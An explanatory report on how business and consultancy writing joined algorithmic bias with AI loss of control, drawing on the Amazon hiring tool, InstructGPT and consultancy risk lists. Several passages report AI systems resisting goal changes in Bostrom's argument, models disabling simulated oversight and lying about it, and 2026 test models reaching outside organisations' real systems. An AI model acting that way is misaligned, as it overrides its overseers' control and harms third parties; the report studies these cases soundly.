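# How Corporate and Consultancy Writing Merged Algorithmic Bias with Loss of Control

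## What is the difference between algorithmic bias and loss of control?

Algorithmic bias is the systematic unfair treatment of people or groups by an automated system, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the extreme case, humanity loses that ability permanently. Since the late 2010s, consultancies, technology vendors and business publishers have often described the two as parts of one problem, under names such as "the control problem" or "AI alignment". Some texts only list both risks together, while others present a biased algorithm as a case of AI escaping human control.

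Researchers have mostly treated them as separate subjects. One well-known example of each makes it fairly easy to see why.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

From 2014, a team at Amazon worked on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew about it. The software was meant to let a recruiter enter 100 résumés, get five back and hire those five people.

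The team, about a dozen people in Edinburgh, built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms and to weigh them by the patterns in those résumés, most of which came from men. The data already contained a preference for men, and training reproduced it without anyone instructing the software to do so. Skills that nearly every technical applicant listed counted for little. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised an applicant's score. The word "women's" lowered it, so captaining a women's chess club counted against an applicant, as did a degree from either of two women's colleges.

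By 2015 Amazon had noticed the bias. Engineers edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but they could not rule out that the models would use other stand-ins for an applicant's sex. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that Dastin's sources called close to random.

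It is harder to say who was harmed. Those sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin names no woman who lost a job because of the tool, and any such woman would have had no way of finding out. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union acknowledged at the time that this could make it extremely difficult to sue an employer over automated hiring.

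Challenging algorithmic bias in court is difficult but possible. Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, must answer claims that its AI screening tools unlawfully weeded out job applicants, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Unlike the Amazon story, the Workday case involves people who say the software wronged them and a court that will hear their claims.

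### The paperclip maker

The control problem is the question of how people can keep control of AI systems more capable than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its most famous illustration in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and its only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

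Bostrom argues separately for two claims that explain why this machine is dangerous, even though it is neither broken nor malicious. The first is that a system that much better at planning and invention could block any attempt to interfere with it. Even one confined to an isolated computer, and able to exchange only text with the outside, might persuade its keepers to let it out. The second is that its goals would be stable, because a rational agent judges its options by the goal it has now. If the paperclip maker let its programmers give it a different goal, fewer paperclips would result, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the change. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with friendly goals to keep them for the same reason, which is why he put so much weight on getting the initial goal right.

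The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the access and opportunity. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In laboratory settings, models had already disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. But the report, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, concludes that the systems it examined could not bring about a real loss of control.

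Small real cases followed within months. On 21 July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its competitor Anthropic reviewed its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth incident. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

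Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the models as disregarding or misreading evidence that the systems were real, and as willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It calls the misreading "biased reasoning", which has nothing to do with bias against groups of people. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, and no attempt to hide anything.

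Whether the Anthropic incidents were loss of control depends on the threshold, which varies a good deal between authors. Many never define control at all, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. It starts with "deviation", harm too small to have national consequences, passes through severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and ends at "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. The Anthropic incidents look like deviation. They fall well short of the international experts' definition, since the company could halt its tests and did, though late. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach after its July review had noticed nothing.

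### One word for several aims

In both examples, a machine does something its makers did not want. AI researchers use the word "alignment" for avoiding this. It means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or society want, and authors differ on which of these they mean. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the word. An aligned system may be one that reliably does the task people give it, one that does not create or worsen undesirable social trends, or one that does not pursue harmful ends of its own, which could lead it to take over. Amazon's tool failed in the first sense when it recommended unqualified people and in the second when it marked down women, but neither failure involved a takeover. The paperclip maker does the task it was given very well, but takes over in the process.

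Jha and colleagues separate harms caused by a system's incompetence from harms caused by a system that is competent but aimed at the wrong thing. Fears of a takeover always concern competent systems, while bias often comes from incompetence, when a system has learned a shallow or skewed association that a better one would not have. (Some social harms do come from systems that work very well, such as a recommendation engine that keeps people clicking until they are addicted.) The two worries can therefore conflict in practice. Someone worried about misinformation will want chatbots to make up fewer facts, but someone worried about a takeover may object that this makes the systems more capable, unless specific countermeasures come with it. Nobody knows yet how large the conflict is, and Jha and colleagues treat it as an empirical question.

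### Victims, evidence, time and remedies

Biased software harms some people and spares or favours others, whereas a complete loss of control would harm everyone. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, connect this to a difference in values. People who work on catastrophe tend to prioritise the greatest number of people, including future generations, while people who work on discrimination prioritise those who already carry most of the burdens.

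The evidence differs as well. An investigator can test a hiring tool or a face recognition system today and compare its error rates for men and women. There is no past case of an AI takeover to examine, so researchers depend on theory, modelling, laboratory studies and a few much milder incidents from 2026. Bristow and colleagues regard the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements that lead to disputes about urgency, money and good faith. Claims about how biased software affects a whole society also go beyond what tests can show, and Jha and colleagues see the difference in how speculative the two subjects are as one of degree.

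Bristow and colleagues think it is inaccurate to call bias the "near-term" problem and loss of control the "long-term" one, though people most readily distinguish them this way. Discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and they thought that failures of control might do significant harm within a decade, if they had not already. The incidents of 2026 support them on loss of control. The two problems still differ in what researchers focus on, since those who study bias look at the flaws of a particular system in use, while those who study loss of control look at where the technology is heading.

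The two problems differ most in their remedies. Technical fixes for bias adjust the data, the training or the outputs to meet a definition of fairness. One definition requires similar treatment for similar people, and another requires equal acceptance or error rates across groups. Some of these criteria cannot all hold at once, so somebody has to choose. There are also legal remedies, and an employer can drop the tool, as Amazon did. Most of these remedies work after the harm has occurred. A court can compensate applicants years after the software rejected them. Nobody could compensate people after a permanent loss of control, so it has to be prevented by testing models for dangerous capabilities, limiting what they can access, monitoring them, and training them not to resist correction.

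### Two research communities

Each problem has its own researchers. Fairness research, also called AI ethics, studies discrimination, accountability and present harms from AI. Catastrophic-risk research, often called AI safety, studies how advanced AI could cause disaster, including human extinction. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces their separate histories. Concern about bias in data-driven systems grew from the mid-2000s among computer scientists who worked on data mining. Journalists' and lawyers' findings about software used in criminal courts strengthened that concern. Fairness researchers gained their own conference, now called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency. Catastrophic-risk research grew out of older worries about machines surpassing the people who made them, and philanthropists interested in human survival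 supported it. In 2021 the field still had no independent conference, and its researchers met in workshops at large AI conferences.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out the 6,442 on either subject. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field.

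Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the camps. This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because a few prolific people hold most academic networks together, whether or not those networks are divided. The top 5% of authors carried 88.1% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other, and still carried 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random across the same network. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of cross-camp pairs could reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5% with random labels.

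The keyword sorting is also rough. The safety keywords include "loss of control" and the ethics keywords include "meaningful human control", and just over half of the authors in the network had matches from both lists across their papers. The study also leaves out preprints, journals and company reports. It therefore shows that the two communities seldom write together at the main conferences, but not that they ignore each other's ideas.

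Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. They regret this gap and would like shared benchmarks and venues to bring the two groups together. Jha and colleagues call those proposals premature, because a count of co-authors cannot show whether the groups' aims are compatible. Bostrom had already called the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of existing automation in the opening sentence of his 2003 abstract. Researchers who want to join the subjects therefore still have to argue for doing so. Business writers joined them anyway, during the same years that the researchers were publishing separately.

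## How did AI researchers and developers come to use "alignment" for both?

AI researchers and developers had begun to use a common vocabulary for bias and loss of control that business writers could adopt. They mostly did not claim that the two were the same problem, but they had a training method that seemed promising for both, and they came to define "alignment" broadly enough to include both.

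### A research agenda about accidents

Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) to turn worries about advanced AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might also throw away a dropped phone, put a wet mop into a socket while trying out mopping strategies, or bring habits that were fine in an office to a factory floor. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with giving Bostrom's concerns a technical form, and they connect the broken vase to his paperclip maker.

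Bias was not one of the five problems. In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on fairness but set it aside, along with privacy and security, to discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, they list how to stop machine-learning systems from discriminating as one of several related topics, with six references and no discussion. Their closest remark to the later complaints about chatbots is that a language model in unfamiliar conditions might produce offensive text with high confidence that nothing was wrong with it.

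"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents broadly enough to include bias. An accident happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results, and the paper names poorly curated training data as one cause. Amazon's recruiting tool fits that definition fairly well. Amodei and colleagues left discrimination out because of the scope they had chosen, and never argued that it was a different kind of problem. They wrote that many of the related topics overlapped with accidents. They also thought that talk of superintelligence tended to become speculative and imprecise, and that work on their own problems would help with both short-term and long-term risks. A writer who wanted to treat bias and loss of control as one problem could build on these points.

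### Brian Christian's book

Brian Christian, a nonfiction author who writes about computer science, began working full-time in 2016 on the book he published four years later as *The Alignment Problem*. He explained why in Wiblin and Harris's 80,000 Hours podcast episode *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021). Bostrom had already warned about existential risk, and Cathy O'Neil had warned about unfair algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Christian saw the two communities "really colliding". He suspected that both were working on the same project, making machine-learning systems do what people want, whether the system was a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion.

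About half of the people Christian tried this view on agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems* and now heads Anthropic, agreed and told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021 Christian believed that more people had come round to his view than had moved away from it. That was his impression of the people he knew. It is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's later findings on co-authorship, since researchers can like the idea of a common project and still write papers with their usual colleagues.

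Christian's *The Alignment Problem* opens with failures of existing systems, according to a long summary posted for alignment researchers on the Alignment Forum. These include image software that labelled Black people as gorillas, gender bias in language models, facial recognition that did badly on minorities, and the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants. They also include a boat-racing program that had learned to pursue the wrong reward. The middle of the book covers the history of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Only the last part, which according to the summary goes "much more deeply into the alignment problem", deals at length with methods for getting advanced systems to pursue objectives that people often cannot state.

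An early medical case probably explains the connection best, though it has little to do with discrimination or runaway machines. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk and could go home. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they admitted these patients at once, probably to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn that care. Amazon's models learned to favour men in much the same way, and the boat-racing program collected points that its makers had meant only as a rough measure of racing well. In all three cases, a system optimised a proxy for what people wanted.

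The website description of Christian's *The Alignment Problem* is less careful. It says researchers call "ethical and potentially existential risks" together the alignment problem, though half of the researchers Christian had asked would not have called them that. It then moves straight on to résumé screening and bail.

Decent evidence suggests that Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* reached executives. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, endorsed it, as did the Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Carnevale (2021), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offers reading list for tech and leadership knowledge*, reports that Nadella also named it among five books he had read that year. A National CIO Review article, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, recommends the book to chief information officers and presents criminal sentencing,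 hiring and autonomous vehicles as examples of one problem. Christian told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that he also wanted to give judges, doctors and policymakers a basic course in machine learning.

A blog post by Vivek Vaidya, an executive at a startup studio, reveals more than endorsements do about what a reader took from Christian's book. Christian had given a keynote at the studio's summit in New Orleans in May 2023, and in *Understanding The AI "Alignment Problem"*, Vaidya (2023) retells one of his examples, a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. The car's software had categories for pedestrians and for cyclists but none for a pedestrian walking a bicycle, so it never applied the brakes. Vaidya calls this the heart of the alignment problem and blames people who overestimate the quality of their data. He then mentions that he runs a company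 that makes tools for checking data, and that he likes to think of it as part of the solution. His version leaves out both discrimination and superintelligence and treats alignment as a data-quality problem.

### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Researchers first used it on simple simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They described GPT-3's original training objective as "misaligned" because predicting the next word on web pages is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

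Their procedure had three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts, some of which the contractors had written themselves.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. It expresses the prediction as a single number, a score for the answer.
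3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that it would score higher in future. Nobody rated anything by hand at this stage.

Developers can then collect rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process. The reward model is only a rough substitute for a person. In a test with the contractors split into groups, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model had little room to improve.

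RLHF leaves open what the ratings should be about. If the contractors mark down slurs, the model will learn to avoid them, which makes RLHF an obvious remedy for offensive output. It also appeals to people worried about Bostrom's paperclip maker, because the system learns the right goal from people's judgements and programmers do not have to write it down in advance. Ouyang and colleagues, who belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, called RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They pointed to earlier work on summarising whole books, where people find the results hard to check directly, as a small-scale version of the difficulty of judging a machine that knows more than its judges.

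They acknowledged that practicing on current models gave them quick feedback about which techniques worked, but did not let them directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Two years later Christian told Hamilton that RLHF and similar techniques had succeeded more than he would have imagined, but that nobody knew how well they would carry over to more capable models.

The paper also brought bias into the definition of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model to act on the user's explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. On this definition, a biased answer is a failure of alignment. Treating bias as a failure to follow the user's intentions is odd, though, because the user may not mind it. Amazon's hiring tool, for example, marked down women, but its users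 were the company's recruiters. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems*, later warned against equating alignment with its use in making chatbots inoffensive.

### What InstructGPT measured

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

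To measure toxicity, meaning rude or hateful text, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue the openings of texts, then had both software and people rate the continuations. When the prompt told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it did no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

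Bias did not improve. To measure it, Ouyang and colleagues used two collections of paired sentences, such as a pair that differs only in whether a nurse is "he" or "she", and compared how probable the model found each sentence. If *p* is the share of the probability that goes to one sentence of the pair, the score is the entropy of the choice in bits:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

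A model with no preference has *p* = 0.5 and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model that gives one sentence a 90% probability scores about 0.47 bits. By this measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when told to be respectful.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because the formula measures how certain a model is, not whether it favors the stereotype. A model that puts 90% on the stereotype gets the same score as one that puts 90% against it. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the instructed models seemed more certain in general, whether or not their choices followed a stereotype. The result doesn't show that RLHF made GPT-3 more prejudiced, but the paper contains no evidence that it made GPT-3 less so.

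The toxicity results make it harder to treat the two problems as one. A model that produces more toxic text when asked has become better at following instructions, which is a modest gain in control, but it has also become more harmful. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that in most cases they did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm.

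Little of this reached the wider public. The abstract of the InstructGPT paper mentions that the model was more truthful and less toxic but leaves out the result on bias. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who build on its models and announced it as the first application of its alignment research to a product. In the trade press, InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) presented the change as an answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation. A method with a history in research on controlling advanced AI had become known as a way to improve what a product says.

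Ouyang and colleagues did consider whose preferences the model learns, a question fairness researchers would recognise. Their contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. The contractors followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. In most cases, only one person compared a given set of answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority when a text particularly affects that minority, and they concede that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

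### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the same kind of training to a mass audience, and users soon complained about politically biased and offensive answers. OpenAI replied the following February with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The post opens with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because of this mission, the company says, it thinks a lot about how its systems behave "in the run-up to AGI". The next sentence of the post turns to the complaints about ChatGPT.

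The explanation that follows is mostly about bias. ChatGPT picks up biases from the internet text it first learns from. Human reviewers then rate sample answers according to OpenAI's guidelines, which forbid them to favour any political group. OpenAI describes any remaining bias as a bug, not a feature. The company promised to reduce biases in ChatGPT's default behaviour, to let users customise it within limits, and to seek public input on those limits. It also said that developing better methods for aligning AI with human values was a top priority, particularly as systems become more capable.

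The post presents fixing today's chatbot as a stage on the way to AGI and uses "alignment" for the work on both, but it doesn't discuss loss of control. It also uses "bias" largely to mean the political slant of an answer, whereas in the Amazon case the word meant unequal treatment of job applicants. A company could remove political slant from a chatbot without making any hiring decision fairer.

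When OpenAI launched GPT-4 a month later, it said it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned". As evidence, it reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, and 29% more likely to follow those policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported these figures along with OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 still created or reinforced biases and that a lot of work remained. Both figures measure how well the model followed the company's rules, not whether it discriminated between groups or whether people could keep control of a much more capable system. A buyer could easily have taken "more aligned" to mean progress on both of those problems.

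### Four principles under one heading

Researchers soon gave this broad usage a formal structure. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, surveyed the field from Peking University and several other institutions, and defined its aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They divided that aim into four principles, with the acronym RICE:

| Principle | What it requires of an AI system |
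| --- | --- |
| Robustness | It works reliably in varied conditions and under attack |
| Interpretability | People can understand its reasoning, and it does not conceal its intentions |
| Controllability | People can direct it and intervene, and it does not resist shutdown or correction |
| Ethicality | It respects social norms and values, which rules out bias against particular groups |

Loss of control is a failure of controllability, and algorithmic bias is a failure of ethicality. Ji and colleagues include ethicality because they think a system should respect moral considerations as well as do the tasks people give it. A system that carried out every instruction but discriminated while doing so would be controllable, though not fully aligned.

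The survey uses "alignment" for both problems but treats them as distinct. In a chart of research methods, Ji and colleagues mark RLHF as serving controllability and ethicality equally, which is probably the plainest statement of the double role that Ouyang and colleagues had given it. The evaluations are largely separate, with those of social concerns serving mainly ethicality and those of extreme risks serving mainly controllability. In the account of how people might lose control, someone builds a superintelligent system, the system pursues large-scale goals that conflict with human values, and people lose control of the future as a result. A biased résumé screener involves none of these steps except, perhaps, the conflict with human values.

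Ji and colleagues say that no definition of alignment is universally accepted, and they describe their principles as intermediate objectives rather than ends in themselves. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) discusses the four-part scheme alongside work that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment with human values, and notes that the meaning of "alignment" may differ across the literature. Jonker and Gomstyn's explainer for IBM, *What is AI alignment?* (2024), omits these caveats. It presents the four principles as ones that researchers have identified, and also cites Christian's book.

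### Alignment in 2026

The IBM explainer is also a rare 2026 example of a developer defining "alignment" for the general public. The version updated in February defines it as building people's values and goals into AI models so that the models are as useful, safe and dependable as they can be. Jonker and Gomstyn count both discrimination and existential risk among the dangers of getting this wrong. They reserve a narrower term, "superalignment", for the concern that a superintelligence might escape human control.

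Anthropic used the word more narrowly in its September 2026 alignment assessment, which covered recklessness, unassigned goals and concealment, but not discrimination between groups of people.

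## When did consultancies and business publishers begin to join the two?

By April 2018 a large consultancy had put algorithmic bias and loss of control on the same list of risks. By 2024 some business authors were describing both as failures to give AI the right values. The change was slow and uneven. Some firms that listed the two risks together also published on bias alone, and an early article about "controlling" algorithms had nothing to do with runaway machines.

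An author can join the two risks to three different degrees:

| Degree | What the author does | Illustration (not a quotation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed together | Puts both risks on one list as separate items | "AI may discriminate, and people may lose control of it" |
| Common heading | Classes both under one named problem | "Misaligned AI may discriminate or escape control" |
| Equated | Offers one as a case of the other | "A biased hiring tool shows that AI is already out of control" |

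Listing two risks together implies little about how they are related. A travel guide can warn about pickpockets and earthquakes on the same page without suggesting any connection. An author who groups two risks under a common heading claims that they share something important, and an author who equates algorithmic bias with loss of control makes a claim about what loss of control is.

Business texts can be hard to place on this scale because "control" has a second meaning in business. Auditors use "internal control" for a procedure that keeps a company's operations within its rules, such as a second signature on large payments. A company can lack internal controls over its software even when the software has not escaped human control.

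### McKinsey on "controlling" algorithms

*Controlling machine-learning algorithms and their biases* (Baer and Kamalnath, 2017), published by the consultancy McKinsey in November 2017, has both ideas in its title but is only about bias, much of it statistical. Its main example is "stability bias", the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Some American mortgage models built before the financial crisis could not mathematically accept a fall in house prices, which was a costly mistake for lenders but not discrimination. The article briefly mentions gender bias as one of the habits of past decision-makers that tests can look for in an algorithm.

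One of their examples does involve a model that stops doing what its owners want. A bank's algorithm marks down applications for long loans because risky customers tend to ask for them. Salespeople work this out and advise risky customers to ask for short loans. The algorithm approves these loans, but the monthly payments are too high and many of the customers default. Loan length was a useful proxy for risk only while nobody knew the bank was using it. Baer and Kamalnath suggest removing the variable or watching for sudden changes in the loan lengths applicants request.

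They use "controlling" to mean this kind of supervision. They recommend standard documentation for each model, a formal check before anyone uses it and regular monitoring afterwards, all of which are internal controls. They compare the procedure to the one large banks already use for their risk models. The article doesn't join the two risks because it never discusses loss of control in the sense of the paperclip maker.

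McKinsey's *Is your bot biased?* (2023), a mailing sent that October, still recommended the article as a "2017 classic" to business leaders who were starting to experiment with generative AI.

### Bain's six risks

The earliest clear case of the two risks on one list comes from Bain & Company. *Tackling AI's Unintended Consequences* (Brahm, 2018), by a San Francisco partner who led the firm's advanced analytics practice, set out six risks for business leaders. The brief gives only a copyright year, but it was out by 17 April, when the blog Eponymous Pickle quoted it in *Unintended Consequences of AI* (2018). The insurance trade magazine Carrier Management picked it up two days later in *Using AI Can Have Unintended Consequences* (2018).

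The six risks are, in order, hidden errors, loss of skill and critical thinking, new openings for manipulation, institutionalised bias, loss of empathy, and loss of control. On bias, Brahm warns mortgage lenders that their algorithms must obey the rules against discrimination by race and gender, then extends the idea to marketing, where an algorithm trained on existing customers will favour those customers' tastes. His example of loss of control is the remote bombing of military targets. He writes that people accept today that a human pilot must be involved, but they may get used to the technology and change their minds.

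An air force that removed its drone pilots would be giving up control by choice and could presumably bring them back, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker would prevent its programmers from regaining control. Brahm's example is closer to a worry about habit, which also appears in the rest of his brief. The brief opens with a driver who depends on his mapping software and still makes several illegal manoeuvres on the way to New York.

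Brahm lists bias and loss of control together under "unintended consequences", but as separate entries, without connecting them. One could argue that the shared heading already joins the two, but it is very loose, since it also covers salespeople who no longer understand their customers.

They do share remedies. Brahm wants top executives to set goals and limits for all the important algorithms in a business, and a product manager to test and audit each one. He also wants companies to regularly ask the people affected for feedback. A product manager could probably catch a biased mortgage algorithm this way. It is less obvious what a product manager could do about autonomous bombing, which is a decision for governments and their armed forces.

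### McKinsey's bank with a person in the loop

McKinsey returned to the subject in 2019 with *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, which divides the sources of risk into five groups. It lists biased results under "models misbehaving", along with unstable models and decisions that customers cannot appeal. The closest it comes to loss of control is under "interaction issues", where an inattentive operator of a heavy machine or a self-driving car fails to overrule the system in time. McKinsey adds that people can also be wrong to overrule a system.

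An inattentive driver loses control of one vehicle for a few seconds, which is a very mild version of the risk. The article uses the phrase "existential crisis", but it refers to the company's survival. At most, the article lists the two risks together.

McKinsey also presented a case study of a European bank whose managers ranked the dangers of their planned AI projects. Poor or biased product recommendations came unexpectedly close to the top. The managers identified the situations in which a loan officer or relationship manager had to be "in the loop" before a recommendation reached a customer, and they required fallback plans in case a model's performance drifted. McKinsey was describing human oversight, the usual answer to worries about autonomous machines, as a remedy for biased advice. It did not call the biased advice itself a failure of control, though that would have been a fairly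 short step.

Other parts of these firms still treated bias as a separate subject. The McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, wrote about fairness in the same year and argued that algorithms can often make less subjective decisions than people do. A later Deloitte paper on model bias begins with a bank whose fraud detector learns to flag older customers as suspicious because its training examples contain too many of them.

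### PwC's "rogue" AI

PwC used much more dramatic language. Its *Responsible AI*, an undated page advertising the firm's services, sorts the risks of AI into six categories: performance, security, control, economic, societal and ethical. It classes bias as a performance risk, alongside errors and instability. Under control, PwC first says that AI needs organisation-wide oversight "similar to any other technology", then lists two risks: that AI will go "rogue" and that people will be unable to control "malevolent AI".

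That is an odd pair of entries for a category about ordinary oversight. Few companies have a procedure for dealing with malevolent software, and Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely dangerous without malice. The page then describes a toolkit with five dimensions, one of which is bias and fairness. None mentions rogue AI, although the robustness and security dimension covers whether a system will "behave as intended". PwC lists "values misalignment" separately, as an ethical risk. Researchers such as Ji and colleagues would group bias, loss of control and misaligned values under "alignment", but PwC put them in three categories.

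The firm's national branches varied the list. PwC's *Responsible AI*, which the Malaysian firm published on 2 July 2021, omits the word "malevolent" and lists a lack of human agency, unclear accountability and "detecting rogue AI and unintended consequences". Discrimination appears twice, once as a performance problem and once as a risk to the enterprise, near reputational damage. The Malaysian page also calls all the preceding categories "inherently ethical risks", which is a small step towards a common heading. The other page has no date, so it is uncertain which version came first and whether PwC toned down its warnings.

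Four years later, PwC's Indian firm brought back the most extreme scenario, AI takeover, in *Driving trust and security in AI*, a brochure with an August 2025 production code. The brochure contains a chart with three levels of risk. The first level covers risks of an AI system, including bias and "control risk". The second covers risks to the enterprise, including its finances and reputation. The third covers risks to whole countries and the world, and includes "AI takeover risk" beside societal and economic risk.

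| PwC page | Where bias appears | Where loss of control appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undated page | Performance | Control |
| Malaysia, July 2021 | Performance and enterprise | Control |
| India, August 2025 | Risks of an AI system | Control risk at system level, takeover at national or global level |

All three list the risks together. The Indian chart separates the risks best, because it distinguishes a faulty product from a disaster for a whole country. But the brochure never explains what "control risk" or "AI takeover risk" means, and a reader has to guess how one might lead to the other.

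### Deloitte's survey about trust

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), the main American business lobby, announced a joint report with Deloitte on 20 July. According to The Consulting Report, a trade site, the survey behind it covered 250 people from many American industries, nearly half of whom held top executive positions or the equivalent.

Deloitte's *Investing in trustworthy AI* reports these answers to a question about six concerns:

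| Concern | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Biases influencing AI decisions | 68% |
| Lack of human accountability or liability | 66% |
| Rogue or unanticipated behaviour of autonomous agents | 60% |
| Lack of explainability | 56% |
| Job losses from automation | 47% |
| Wider divides between workers with and without AI skills | 37% |

Deloitte asked which concerns would significantly reduce the trust of customers and consumers, so the result doesn't show that most executives themselves feared both biased and rogue AI. An executive who considered rogue AI pure science fiction could still have selected it, believing that films had made customers worry about it. The phrase "rogue or unanticipated" is also broad enough to cover any serious malfunction. Deloitte's examples are a surgical system in a hospital and a system that regulates temperature or power in a workplace, where an unexpected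 decision might injure someone.

Deloitte did not publish how many people chose both concerns, but since 68% chose one and 60% chose the other, between 28% (about 70 people) and 60% of respondents must have chosen both. Even those people may have seen no connection between the two. More respondents thought the government could reduce unwanted bias (66%) than thought it could deal with rogue or unwanted behaviour (50%).

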